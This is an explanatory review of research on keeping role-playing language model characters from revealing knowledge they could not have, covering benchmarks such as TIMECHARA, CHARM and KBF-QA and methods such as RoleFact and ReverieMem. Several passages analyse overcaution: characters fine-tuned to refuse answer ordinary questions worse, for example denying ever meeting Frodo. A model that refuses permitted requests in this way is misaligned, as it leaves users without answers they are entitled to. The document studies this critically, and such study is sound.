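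Removing the event prevented leaks as well as the view did, but it also removed what a witness should be able to report, such as seeing Alex put something away. Characters reported the observable part in only 32% of replies when the whole event was removed, compared with 100% under the view.

The view depends on a correct record of who perceived what. Zhang's scenes were short, with a single hidden fact and a standard description of the observable part. A longer story needs more judgement about what to include. In the Sunshine mystery, for example, Dr. Ling's view should contain the thumping she hears but not the fact that Secretary Wen is causing it. The game's writers or the scaffold must make that distinction for every such event. The view also can't remove anything the model learned in training.

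## Knowledge from training that the character could not have

Yuriko, a resident of the small simulated town of Smallville, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". An eighteenth-century economist with the same name wrote that book. The model had learned about him in training and attributed his work to the neighbour.

The model's knowledge of the book is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so filtering the prompt wouldn't have helped here. A familiar name can be enough to bring that knowledge out. A developer could rename the neighbour, but a game about Hamlet has to use his name. Doing without the training isn't an option either, because the model also learned English from it.

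Knowledge the character could not have can come from the wrong era (Queen Victoria compares smartphones), from another fictional world (Gandalf discusses the teachers at Hogwarts), or from later in the character's own story.

Finally, a character can show more expertise than the person in the profile would have. In *TailorRPA*, Gao, Xin and Xu (2025) describe a commercial role-playing model, Tongyi Xingchen, playing an average high-school girl. When a user asked how two layers of a computer network relate, the character began to explain the seven-layer model of network protocols. Misplaced expertise is harder to judge than a wrong date, since some high-school girls do know about networks. It can also affect invented characters, because a model that was never trained on the Sunshine mystery could still have Boatman Wang discuss poisons as knowledgeably as Dr. Ling.

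### Training on scenes of ignorance

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, called the problem character hallucination and tried to remove it through training. They trained nine copies of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, each on about 1,600 scenes from the life of one character, such as Beethoven, Cleopatra or Voldemort. GPT-3.5 wrote the scenes from the characters' profiles. They also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which somebody keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character reacts with confusion.

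In one interview, three models playing Beethoven were asked how to write a quick sort, a standard sorting program, in the programming language Python. The model trained without protective scenes answered the question. The model trained with them said he didn't understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a prompt, said he was not familiar with Python, but in the same reply showed knowledge Beethoven could not have had by comparing arranging notes in music to arranging elements in a sorting algorithm.

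The full test had 1,307 questions, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The trained characters scored higher than prompted models of the same size on avoiding impossible knowledge, but the evidence that the protective scenes themselves helped is mostly examples like Beethoven's. The questions were also fairly easy. A later count found only 57 about the character's future, all of them about a different era or story. Every character needs its own model, so the method becomes impractical if the same character has to appear at many points in a story.

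### Fixing a character at a point in the story

That later count comes from Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TIMECHARA*, who built a harder test. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each question fixes the character at a particular moment, such as Christmas in Hermione's first year at school. The questions are about:

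- future events, as when somebody asks first-year Harry who his wife is
- past events the character missed, as when somebody asks Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak
- past events the character attended, as when Ron gets the same question
- general facts about the past, sometimes with a false premise, such as how Harry came to be in Slytherin

The prompt stated the moment and told the model not to mention anything that happens later. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer as consistent or inconsistent, using a note of what the character should know. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were marked consistent on a sample of 600 questions.

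| Method | Future | Missed | Attended | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 |
| With retrieved passages from the past | 51.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 74.5 |
| Narrative-Experts | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| Narrative-Experts with those passages | 95.5 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 79.5 |

The second row shows that filtering the prompt achieves little. The search could return only passages from before the character's moment, but GPT-4o failed about half of the questions about the future. An unfiltered search can make a model do worse on those questions. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 46.5% to 33.5%.

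Narrative-Experts adds one or two calls to the same model before the character answers. In the first, the model identifies the book and chapter the question refers to. If that chapter comes after the character's current point in the story, Narrative-Experts adds a hint not to answer the question or mention any later events. If it comes before, the model determines in a second call whether the character was there. If the character wasn't, Narrative-Experts adds a hint not to imply that they were.

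The method uses the model's knowledge of the plot to stop the character from using that knowledge, so the model must know the plot well. On questions about the future, GPT-3.5's score rose only from 29.0% to 47.5%, and Mistral 7B's from 44.5% to 55.0%. The hints can also be wrong. GPT-4o's score on events the character had attended fell by seven points, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to occasional wrong predictions. But that part of the test had only 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's score didn't fall.

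Some of the failures may come from the model being too agreeable rather than from knowledge leaking from training. One question asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, which they do a year later. The question supplies the event, so the model could play along without recalling it from training.

### Checking claims against the story

Another method drafts an answer first and then removes what the character shouldn't have said. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, call it RoleFact. It works in five steps:

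1. The model drafts an answer from the character profile and retrieved scenes from the script.
2. It splits the draft into short factual claims.
3. It compares each claim with the retrieved scenes and keeps those the scenes support.
4. For each remaining claim, it answers the question of whether the story supports it *m* times. If it says yes *k* times, the claim stays when k/m ≥ t.
5. It rewrites the answer without the claims that failed.

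The threshold *t* controls how much the scaffold relies on the model's training. Sadeq and colleagues set it at 0.6, so with ten repetitions a claim would need six votes. A higher threshold reduces leaks but also makes answers less informative.

RoleFact was tested on characters from film and play scripts. Some questions mixed fictional worlds. One asked Anakin from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek* had influenced him. With an ordinary prompt, the model playing Anakin praised Spock as a wise mentor, but with RoleFact it denied knowing him. On such questions, RoleFact raised the share of GPT-3.5's claims that the evidence supported from 0.61 to 0.72, and the number of supported claims per answer hardly changed (3.8 and 3.7). A stricter version, which kept only claims found in the retrieved scenes, had a share of 0.65 and 2.8 supported claims per answer.

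RoleFact also reduced spoilers. In interviews about a particular scene, claims that revealed later events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers. When first-year Harry was asked what Snape's look at him meant, he talked about the prophecy and Snape's guilt and final actions with the ordinary prompt, but guessed dislike and suspicion with RoleFact.

The remaining spoilers may partly come from step 4. In that step, the model judges whether the whole story supports a claim, and the prompt sets no cut-off at the current scene. If Harry mentions something that happens six books later, a model that can recall the books should vote yes. Adding the cut-off to the prompt would be an obvious improvement.

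The researchers also hid the characters' names from the model, which is about as close as a scaffold can get to filtering out knowledge from training. The share of supported claims fell from 0.72 to 0.56, so much of what the model remembered about these stories was evidently correct and useful.

### Recognising the limit and answering anyway

Newer models handle some kinds of impossible knowledge much better. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 20 historical characters, real and fictional, including Shakespeare and Sherlock Holmes. They first checked whether the model recognised the character's limits by asking, for example, whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, they asked the model, playing Shakespeare, who taught her to play. It could choose from four concrete answers or "I cannot answer that question", which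 was always correct.

The gap in the table is the percentage of cases in which the model recognised the limit but still chose a concrete answer.

| Model | Recognises the limit | Declines to answer | Gap: modern concepts | Gap: modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
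| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash rarely had a historical character talk about smartphone batteries, but they kept to the character's knowledge less reliably when asked about particular people. In 643 of these cases, GPT-5.5 identified that the character could not know the answer but still chose a concrete one, and 519 of those answers were factually correct.

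Han and colleagues conclude that models know the fact and fail to suppress it. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 well but GPT-4o poorly. By their counts, only 60 of GPT-4o's roughly 570 concrete answers about modern people and characters were correct. The rest were wrong options, which looks more like a tendency to answer instead of declining than a failure to suppress something it knew.

The format may have encouraged this. The prompt instructed the model to choose the answer the character would most likely give, and "I cannot answer that question" doesn't sound much like Shakespeare. In a conversation, he could ask who Beth Harmon is. The test also can't detect excessive caution, because declining is always correct.

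When the two questions came one after the other in the same conversation, GPT-4o declined to answer about modern people and characters in 80.6% of cases, up from 10.4%. The first question may have made the model apply the limit on the character's knowledge, or the model may only have kept its second answer consistent with its first. Either might satisfy a developer who only needs the character to stop reciting facts, but knowledge from training can also affect the character's opinions and choices, where it is much harder to see.

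### Real products and invented twins

Survey researchers sometimes have a language model fill in a questionnaire as many different people. One of these personas may never have heard of a product that the model has read about. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model playing such a persona rates the product as if it knew nothing about it. A rating has no correct answer, so they compared each real item with an invented one. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb".

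Zhang's twin scenes use a similar comparison for facts hidden in the prompt. Here the fact comes from the model's training, so its twin has to be something absent from that training. The researchers generated 1,158 candidates using a nonsense-word generator and a language model from outside the tested families. They discarded 697 because at least one tested model answered that it recognised them, and used 178 of the rest.

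The 178 real items were obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Published sources described 88 of them favourably and 90 unfavourably. Three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the personas, which rated real and invented items from 1 to 7. The experiment had 145,560 trials.

The researchers established a persona's ignorance in three ways. In 32,760 trials, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. In two further sets of 56,400 trials, the model had to say whether the persona knew the item, before or after rating it. For the low-knowledge personas, the researchers counted only trials where the model answered "no". The table shows the average rating of the real item minus that of its twin.

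| Reason to treat the persona as ignorant | Favourable items | Unfavourable items |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states it | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| The persona says so before rating | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| The persona says so after rating | +0.47 | +0.10 |

If the personas had ignored everything the model knew, and the twins were a fair match, these numbers should all be close to zero. The main result, +0.32, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.41. The difference was positive on all five endpoints, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored above their twins. The effect is small compared with the gap for expert personas, who were free to use what the model knew and rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

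In a separate test, Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of an item and then asked whether they knew it. They used 24 of the real items and two of the endpoints. In 96 questions at each endpoint, no persona claimed to know the item.

Asking the character whether it knows something is therefore not a sufficient test, because the prompt has just supplied the answer and the model only has to repeat it. The prompt does not supply the rating, so the model's associations with the name can influence it. Similarly, a suspect in a game who truthfully denies having heard of a poison might still handle the bottle containing it with suspicious care.

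### The household chemicals

The near-zero average for unfavourable items hides a negative effect among household chemicals. Under the explicit statement of ignorance, favourable chemicals scored 0.285 points above their twins and unfavourable ones scored 0.565 below, so the personas seemed to respond to hazards they were not supposed to know about.

Two influences could be at work. A real name may seem more familiar than an invented one, which would shift the ratings of all real items in the same direction. Call this shift F. The facts about an item could also raise the rating of a favourable item and lower that of an unfavourable one by the same amount, S. Then:

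- favourable difference = F + S = 0.285
- unfavourable difference = F − S = −0.565

Adding the equations and halving gives F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140. Subtracting them and halving gives S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425. So for household chemicals, the facts seem to matter more than familiarity.

Brands showed the opposite pattern. Favourable brands scored 0.505 above their invented twins and unfavourable ones scored 0.631 above theirs, so F = 0.568 and S = −0.063. The personas preferred real companies to invented ones, even when the real company had a bad record.

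The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The question about chemicals asked how safe the product was around the home, which is what the unfavourable facts are about. The question about brands asked how likely the persona was to buy from the company. Unfavourable items scored 0.359 below their twins in the two areas with the most direct questions, and 0.438 above them in the two with the least direct. These differences mostly cancel out in the overall average. But the researchers chose this grouping after seeing the average, and the products changed along with the questions, so the wording may not be the cause.

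### How well the twins match

The result depends on whether the only important difference between "psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb" is that the model has learned about one of them. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The names differ as strings of letters. "Husk" suggests something natural, and a person who had never heard of psyllium could work that out too.
- Even without a persona, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones. The invented names evidently kept some of the flavour of the originals.
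- Across the larger pool of items, the number of tokens distinguished real names from invented ones slightly better than the researchers' own limit allowed.
- The models that took the test also screened the twins, so the screening could remove only names they admitted to recognising.
- Each real item had just one twin, and one odd-sounding name can distort a pair.

Lee and colleagues also didn't survey people who knew nothing about the items, and such people might well prefer a real name to an invented one. The experiment shows that a persona told it has never heard of something still treats a real name differently from an invented one, but it can't show how much of the 0.32 points is leaked knowledge and how much is a reasonable guess from the sound of a word.

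### Teaching a model to refuse

Since no filter can remove the knowledge, several groups have tried to change the model. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, LoRA trains only a few million additional ones, and the third method edits the model's internal activity while it runs.

The editing method depends on the fact that each layer of the model represents a question as a vector, h. The researchers took pairs of questions, one that the character should refuse and one that it should answer, and averaged the difference between their vectors at each layer:

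d = (1/N) Σ (h_refuse − h_answer)

They set the dimensions of d that varied most from pair to pair to zero, to remove noise. When a new question arrives, the scaffold computes the cosine similarity between its vector and d. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the scaffold adds a multiple of d:

h ← h + λd

This pushes the model towards refusing, and λ controls how strongly. The next table shows the average scores, out of 2, that GPT-4o gave four small open models.

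| Method | Ordinary questions | Another fictional world | Conflict with the profile | False premise | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Editing improved the refusals about as much as training did and barely changed ordinary answers. No method did well with false premises or with events the character had missed. Liu and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect from the models' internal vectors when a question came from another fictional world, but were less able to detect when Gandalf was absent from a scene. This is a likely reason for the poor results, since editing can do little if the model doesn't represent the difference clearly. Five readers who graded one of the models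 by hand saw no improvement from editing on missed events, where the score stayed at 1.02.

These results seem to contradict those of Han and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 1.99 out of 2 when characters were asked about other fictional worlds, yet it almost never declined Han's multiple-choice questions about modern people and characters. The most likely explanation is that Liu's characters could answer freely, so Gandalf could say in character that Harry Potter was not part of his world.

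### When a character refuses too much

A model playing Gandalf should be able to say how he felt when he first saw Frodo. Liu and colleagues give "I have no memory of ever meeting a Frodo" as an example of a wrong answer, and it would ruin a conversation at least as much as mentioning Hogwarts would. Scores on ordinary questions fell from 1.87 to 1.75 or 1.72 after fine-tuning, which suggests that training a model to refuse in character can damage the answers it should give.

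The mix of training examples presumably affects whether a model shows knowledge its character could not have. For the *TailorRPA* dataset, Gao and colleagues used five general questions that suited the character for every question beyond the character's knowledge. Their schoolgirl character then gave a natural reply to a question about networks, apologising that it might be a bit too difficult for her.

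Fine-tuning on role-play data can also weaken a model's general abilities, and the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a marked loss. Refusals of risky requests rose after the training, but those requests involved topics such as sex and politics, so the increase doesn't show whether a character keeps to what it could know.

A character who knows nothing will do well on a test that counts only refusals, so it makes sense to score recall and refusal together, as one test in the next section does. Model judges can have the opposite bias. In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, Narrative-Experts lowered GPT-4o's personality grade from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7, and the judge seemed to give higher grades to characters who disclosed things freely, whether or not they could have known them.

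## Giving each character a memory limited to its own viewpoint

Early in *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes sees a messenger through his window and tells Dr. Watson that the man is a retired sergeant of Marines. The man later confirms it. *Staying In Character* uses this scene to illustrate a leak, in which a model playing Inspector Lestrade might confirm Holmes's deduction even though Lestrade wasn't there and had no way of knowing about it.

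Retrieval can cause this leak even when it works as intended. Suppose every character built from the novel shares one memory store containing the whole book, and someone asks Lestrade what the messenger used to do for a living. The scaffold searches for the passages most similar to the question and will probably rank the Baker Street scene first. The search measures only relevance to the question, so it returns the same scene whichever character is speaking. A more accurate search would put the scene in Lestrade's prompt more often.

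Smallville and ThinkThrice avoided this problem by giving each character a separate memory store. But a novel mixes all the characters' experiences in one text, so someone has to work out what each character knew and when.

### Separate stores and visibility tags

*Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) describes a simple game setup in which several innkeepers can share one small language model, but each has a separate record of past conversations with the player and a separate store of background knowledge. According to Zhang, a 2026 system called MENTOR also keeps a separate memory for each role, so that information doesn't flow between roles.

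With separate stores, the scaffold has to save nine copies of a fact that nine characters know. The alternative is to save it once in a shared store, with a visibility tag listing the nine characters. If a tenth character finds out, the scaffold only has to add a name to the tag.

Fixed rules make it easy to determine what each player in a game may know. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a version of Werewolf in which only the game engine has the full list of roles. Before each decision, the scaffold builds a player's prompt from the public history, that player's private history, the public status of the players and the legal moves. Only the werewolves receive information about their teammates, and only the seer, who can check another player's role, receives the result. The scaffold's code enforces these limits, so they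 don't depend on the model following an instruction.

### What ReverieMem stores

ReverieMem, the system in *Staying In Character*, has to work out the limits of each character's memory from a novel. The researchers list the main characters and their aliases, and a language model divides the book into scenes and builds three kinds of memory from those scenes. For eight novels, this produced memories for 50 characters across 360 scenes.

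The model writes a first-person summary of each scene for every main character who was present, and none for characters who were absent. It does this without access to later parts of the book. Watson's summary of meeting Holmes covers what he understood, did and felt, including a mild suspicion when his friend Stamford hesitated to describe Holmes.

The model also extracts individual facts, 12,468 in all, each with five parts:

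f = (s, p, o, κ, V)

Here s, p and o are a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Drebber, went to, Euston Station). The cause, κ, is included if the novel states one, and V is the visibility tag. When the scaffold searches for facts on behalf of a character c, it searches only those whose tags include c:

F_c = {f ∈ F : c ∈ V(f)}

A character can get onto a tag by four routes:

| Route | Who may know the fact | Example |
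|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Those who took part | Stangerson travels to Euston Station with Drebber |
| Observation | Those who perceived it without taking part | Jefferson Hope follows the two men and sees them arrive |
| Organisational sharing | Members of a group in which the fact is public | The Reform Club displays Phileas Fogg's photograph |
| Common knowledge | Everyone in the story's world | Summer evenings are long in Tom Sawyer's town |

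The model records its reasons for each tag, and the researchers check the fact and the reasons against the scene.

None of the four routes clearly covers hearing about an event from somebody else. In the Euston Station example, the printed tag lists only Hope and Stangerson, but Lestrade also learns where Drebber went, because in the novel he takes down Hope's account of the pursuit in shorthand after Hope's arrest. Lestrade's summary of the scene could still include what he heard.

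A murder mystery would need such a route more than any other scenario, because the players learn most of what they know from one another. The scaffold would also have to distinguish claims from facts. If Mate Zhang says he delivered the goods at 8 a.m., everyone in the room knows he said so, but not whether it is true.

ReverieMem's third kind of memory is a set of speech patterns, which serve much the same purpose as the facets in Wang and colleagues' profile of Tom Sawyer. Holmes has 50, including unrestrained joy, as when he shouts "I've found it!" in the laboratory, and calm detachment, as when he tells Watson to do as he likes. Each pattern has a short description and lines from the novel for the model to imitate. The system also records how each character's emotions change through the book and what triggers the changes.

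### From a question to a finished line

One of the researchers' test questions is for Dr. Seward, who runs an asylum in *Dracula*. It asks where his patient went on the night he slipped away. Seward and his attendants had found the patient, Renfield, in the grounds of a deserted house. ReverieMem would process the question roughly as follows (the sub-query in step 2 is an invented example):

1. The scaffold searches Seward's scene summaries up to the current point in the story and finds the night of the escape.
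2. The model reads the summaries, restates what the question is asking, and writes a sub-query about a missing detail, such as "Where did we catch up with Renfield?"
3. The scaffold searches the facts whose tags include Seward and collects the closest matches.
4. The model judges whether the scenes and facts support an answer. If they don't, it writes a new sub-query and the scaffold searches again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
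5. The model draws a conclusion from what the scaffold has found.
6. In parallel, the model decides whether the moment is emotionally important. If so, it updates Seward's emotional state and chooses a speech pattern to match. Otherwise, it keeps the previous pattern.
7. The model writes one to three sentences as Seward, using the scenes, the facts, the conclusion and the pattern.

The final prompt lets the character draw small inferences from the facts, but not add details that its memories don't contain. Lestrade could therefore still work out a messenger's past for himself if he had seen the man. If the memories don't support an answer, the character must say so in its own voice.

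### Testing recall and refusal together

General role-play scores don't separately measure how often a character reveals things it shouldn't know. *DREAM* (2026), for example, links a character's past events in a graph of causes and reports a 14.5% improvement in storyline consistency on the CoSER benchmark. It attributes this partly to preventing leaks of later events, but storyline consistency can improve for many other reasons.

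KBF-QA, the benchmark in *Staying In Character*, is a more direct test, with 4,386 multiple-choice questions from the eight novels, each put to a character at a particular point in the story. The character can choose one of four answers or "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." It should answer the 2,442 questions whose answers it could know and decline the other 1,944.

Seward should, for example, decline to answer when asked whom his dear friend imitated in private. The friend is Lucy, who wrote in her diary that she would imitate Mina, and he hasn't learned of this yet. The characters pool their diaries and letters later in the novel, so the right response to such a question can depend on when in the story someone asks it.

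In BookWorld, an earlier system that builds characters from novels, Seward answered "Mr. Swales" when asked who Lucy was imitating. The correct answer was Mina, so his answer was wrong but didn't leak a secret. The benchmark counts false guesses and leaked secrets as the same mistake, so a low refusal rate doesn't show how many secrets were leaked.

The combined score is a harmonic mean of the two accuracies, weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

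score = (n_recall + n_refusal) / (n_recall / recall + n_refusal / refusal)

ReverieMem answered 68.1% of the first kind correctly and declined 81.2% of the second:

4,386 / (2,442 / 0.681 + 1,944 / 0.812) = 4,386 / 5,980 ≈ 73.3%

(The formula printed in the paper has the refusal accuracy in both denominators. This is evidently a slip, since the version here reproduces the reported scores.)

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is low if either one is low, so a character who declined every question would get a combined score of zero, despite being right on 44% of the questions.

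All the systems in the next table used GPT-5-mini, and all the figures are percentages.

| Method | Recall | Refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

Ordinary retrieval greatly improved the characters' answers about what they could know, compared with the profile alone, but with it they declined only a tenth of the questions they should have declined. Refusal rates were similar with two search methods that are more elaborate: 8.7% with RAPTOR, which summarises a text at several levels, and 11.3% with HippoRAG, which builds a graph from it. With a third, ComoRAG, the characters declined 45.9% of these questions, but recall was only 33.0%, so the combined score of 37.7 was about the same as with the profile alone.

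ReverieMem scored highest on all eight novels. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from about 28 points on *Treasure Island* to 44 on *Paradise Lost*.

This comparison favours ReverieMem, however, because the visibility assignments also determine which questions a character should decline. If a tag wrongly hid a fact from Seward and the researchers missed the mistake, he would probably decline a question about it and the benchmark would count this as correct. The test therefore shows how well the system works when its tags agree with the answer key. This is close to the situation of a game developer who decides what each character knows, but not to that of somebody who has a language model tag a novel and doesn't check the results.

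### Which parts prevent the leaks

The researchers also tested versions of ReverieMem with parts removed or changed. The two with altered tags kept the same facts as the full system.

| Version | Recall | Refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| No visibility limit | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Random visibility tags | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| No scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
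| No individual facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |

Removing the visibility limit lowered refusal by 31.4 points, as one would expect. It also lowered recall by 13.1 points, perhaps because facts about other people's experiences displaced the character's own knowledge in the search results.

Random tags had little effect on refusal but cut recall by more than half. They presumably hid many facts that the characters should have known, so the characters often declined when they could have answered. A developer who looked only at refusals might think these tags worked almost as well as the correct ones.

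The version without individual facts has the same problem, but worse. Its characters declined 93.1% of the questions they should have declined, but they could answer hardly any of the others. Scene summaries evidently leave out most of the details the questions are about. Scored by ordinary accuracy, this version would still get about 47% of all the questions right, more than any of the six methods compared with ReverieMem.

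Without the scene summaries, the characters answered more of the questions they could answer but declined only 47.0% of those they couldn't, even though the visibility tags were still in place. Removing the summaries reduced refusals slightly more than removing the visibility limit did. The paper doesn't establish why. Perhaps a few loosely related facts encourage the model to guess, whereas a first-person account of the scene makes it clearer what the character experienced.

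The tags also account for only part of ReverieMem's lead. It still scored 13.9 points more than BookWorld without the visibility limit, and 2.9 points more even with random tags. The sub-queries and the instruction to admit when the memories don't support an answer may have contributed to the lead.

The full system still failed to decline almost a fifth of the questions about facts the character couldn't know. Zhang's observed-only view had stopped such leaks completely, but the hidden facts in those scenes were arbitrary pairings of objects and places, whereas GPT-5-mini probably knew at least some of these novels from its training. The true answer also appears among the multiple-choice options.

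### Do the speech patterns make characters more expressive?

To test expression, the researchers had ReverieMem generate scenes from 226 plot outlines, and GPT-4o graded them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows four of these qualities.

| Version | Knowledge accuracy | Emotional expression | Personality traits | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.88 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 3.22 |
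| No speech patterns | 4.80 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| No scene summaries | 4.82 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.37 |
| No individual facts | 4.68 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.47 |

*Staying In Character* interprets the large drops in the grades for emotional expression and personality traits as evidence that the speech patterns help. But removing the scene summaries or the facts lowered both grades slightly more than removing the patterns did. It is hard to see why a character without a list of facts would lose exactly as much emotional expression as one without scene summaries.

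The grading method may be responsible. GPT-4o graded the full system's story and the reduced version's story as a pair, so it may simply have given high grades to the story it preferred and middling grades to the other. Its knowledge grades also hardly changed when the researchers removed the facts, even though recall on KBF-QA fell sharply.

The full system did worse than the reduced versions on only one of the seven qualities, adaptability. The researchers suggest a trade-off between consistency and adaptability. This could explain the effect of the speech patterns, since a character who imitates lines from the novel may respond less well to situations the novel doesn't contain. But adaptability also rose when the researchers removed either of the other two kinds of memory, so the speech patterns can't be the whole explanation.

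In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the better of two stories, one with the speech patterns and one without. The version with patterns won 58.3% of 60 comparisons on fidelity to the character when there was a plot outline and 50.0%, the same as chance, when there wasn't. It won 93.3% on writing quality in both cases. The researchers note that both versions still had preset lines and behaviours from BookWorld, which could have kept the characters consistent without the patterns.

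Across five models, the complete system won an average of 78.86% of its comparisons with BookWorld. Its advantage over a plain character profile varied more between models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and no plot outline, it won only 30.4% of comparisons with the profile on character fidelity and 33.9% on resemblance to a real person. The extra material may worsen the performance that a large model like this one can already give from a short profile.

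### The cost of building and running it

ReverieMem used an average of 3,881 tokens and 6.44 seconds per reply, a little over twice the 1,655 tokens and 2.96 seconds used with a profile alone. It used only 7.4% more tokens than a single-pass method and took 11.6% longer.

These figures don't include the work of building the memories. The scaffold does this once per book, but the researchers also had to check the facts and their tags, which average more than 1,500 per novel. No independent annotators repeated the checks, so we don't know how often careful readers would disagree about what a character could know. The researchers also discarded questions where a character's knowledge was ambiguous, and a long story probably contains many such cases.

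The KBF-QA test used only GPT-5-mini. Models differed widely in Zhang's experiments, so a newer model might decline more often without tags, or gain less from them.

The novels in the test include detective fiction, but the researchers leave several harder cases for future work, including witnesses who contradict one another, unreliable narrators, and detective plots that deliberately give people different information. A murder mystery game can combine all three.

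ReverieMem also doesn't model what each character thinks the others know, which characters need to keep a secret. Boatman Wang wants to hide the smuggling from his daughter-in-law, Dr. Ling, so he has to judge how much she has already found out. The visibility tags would record whether she knows, but the scaffold couldn't just copy them into Wang's prompt, because he may not know that himself. It would need a separate record of what Wang believes she knows, including his mistakes.
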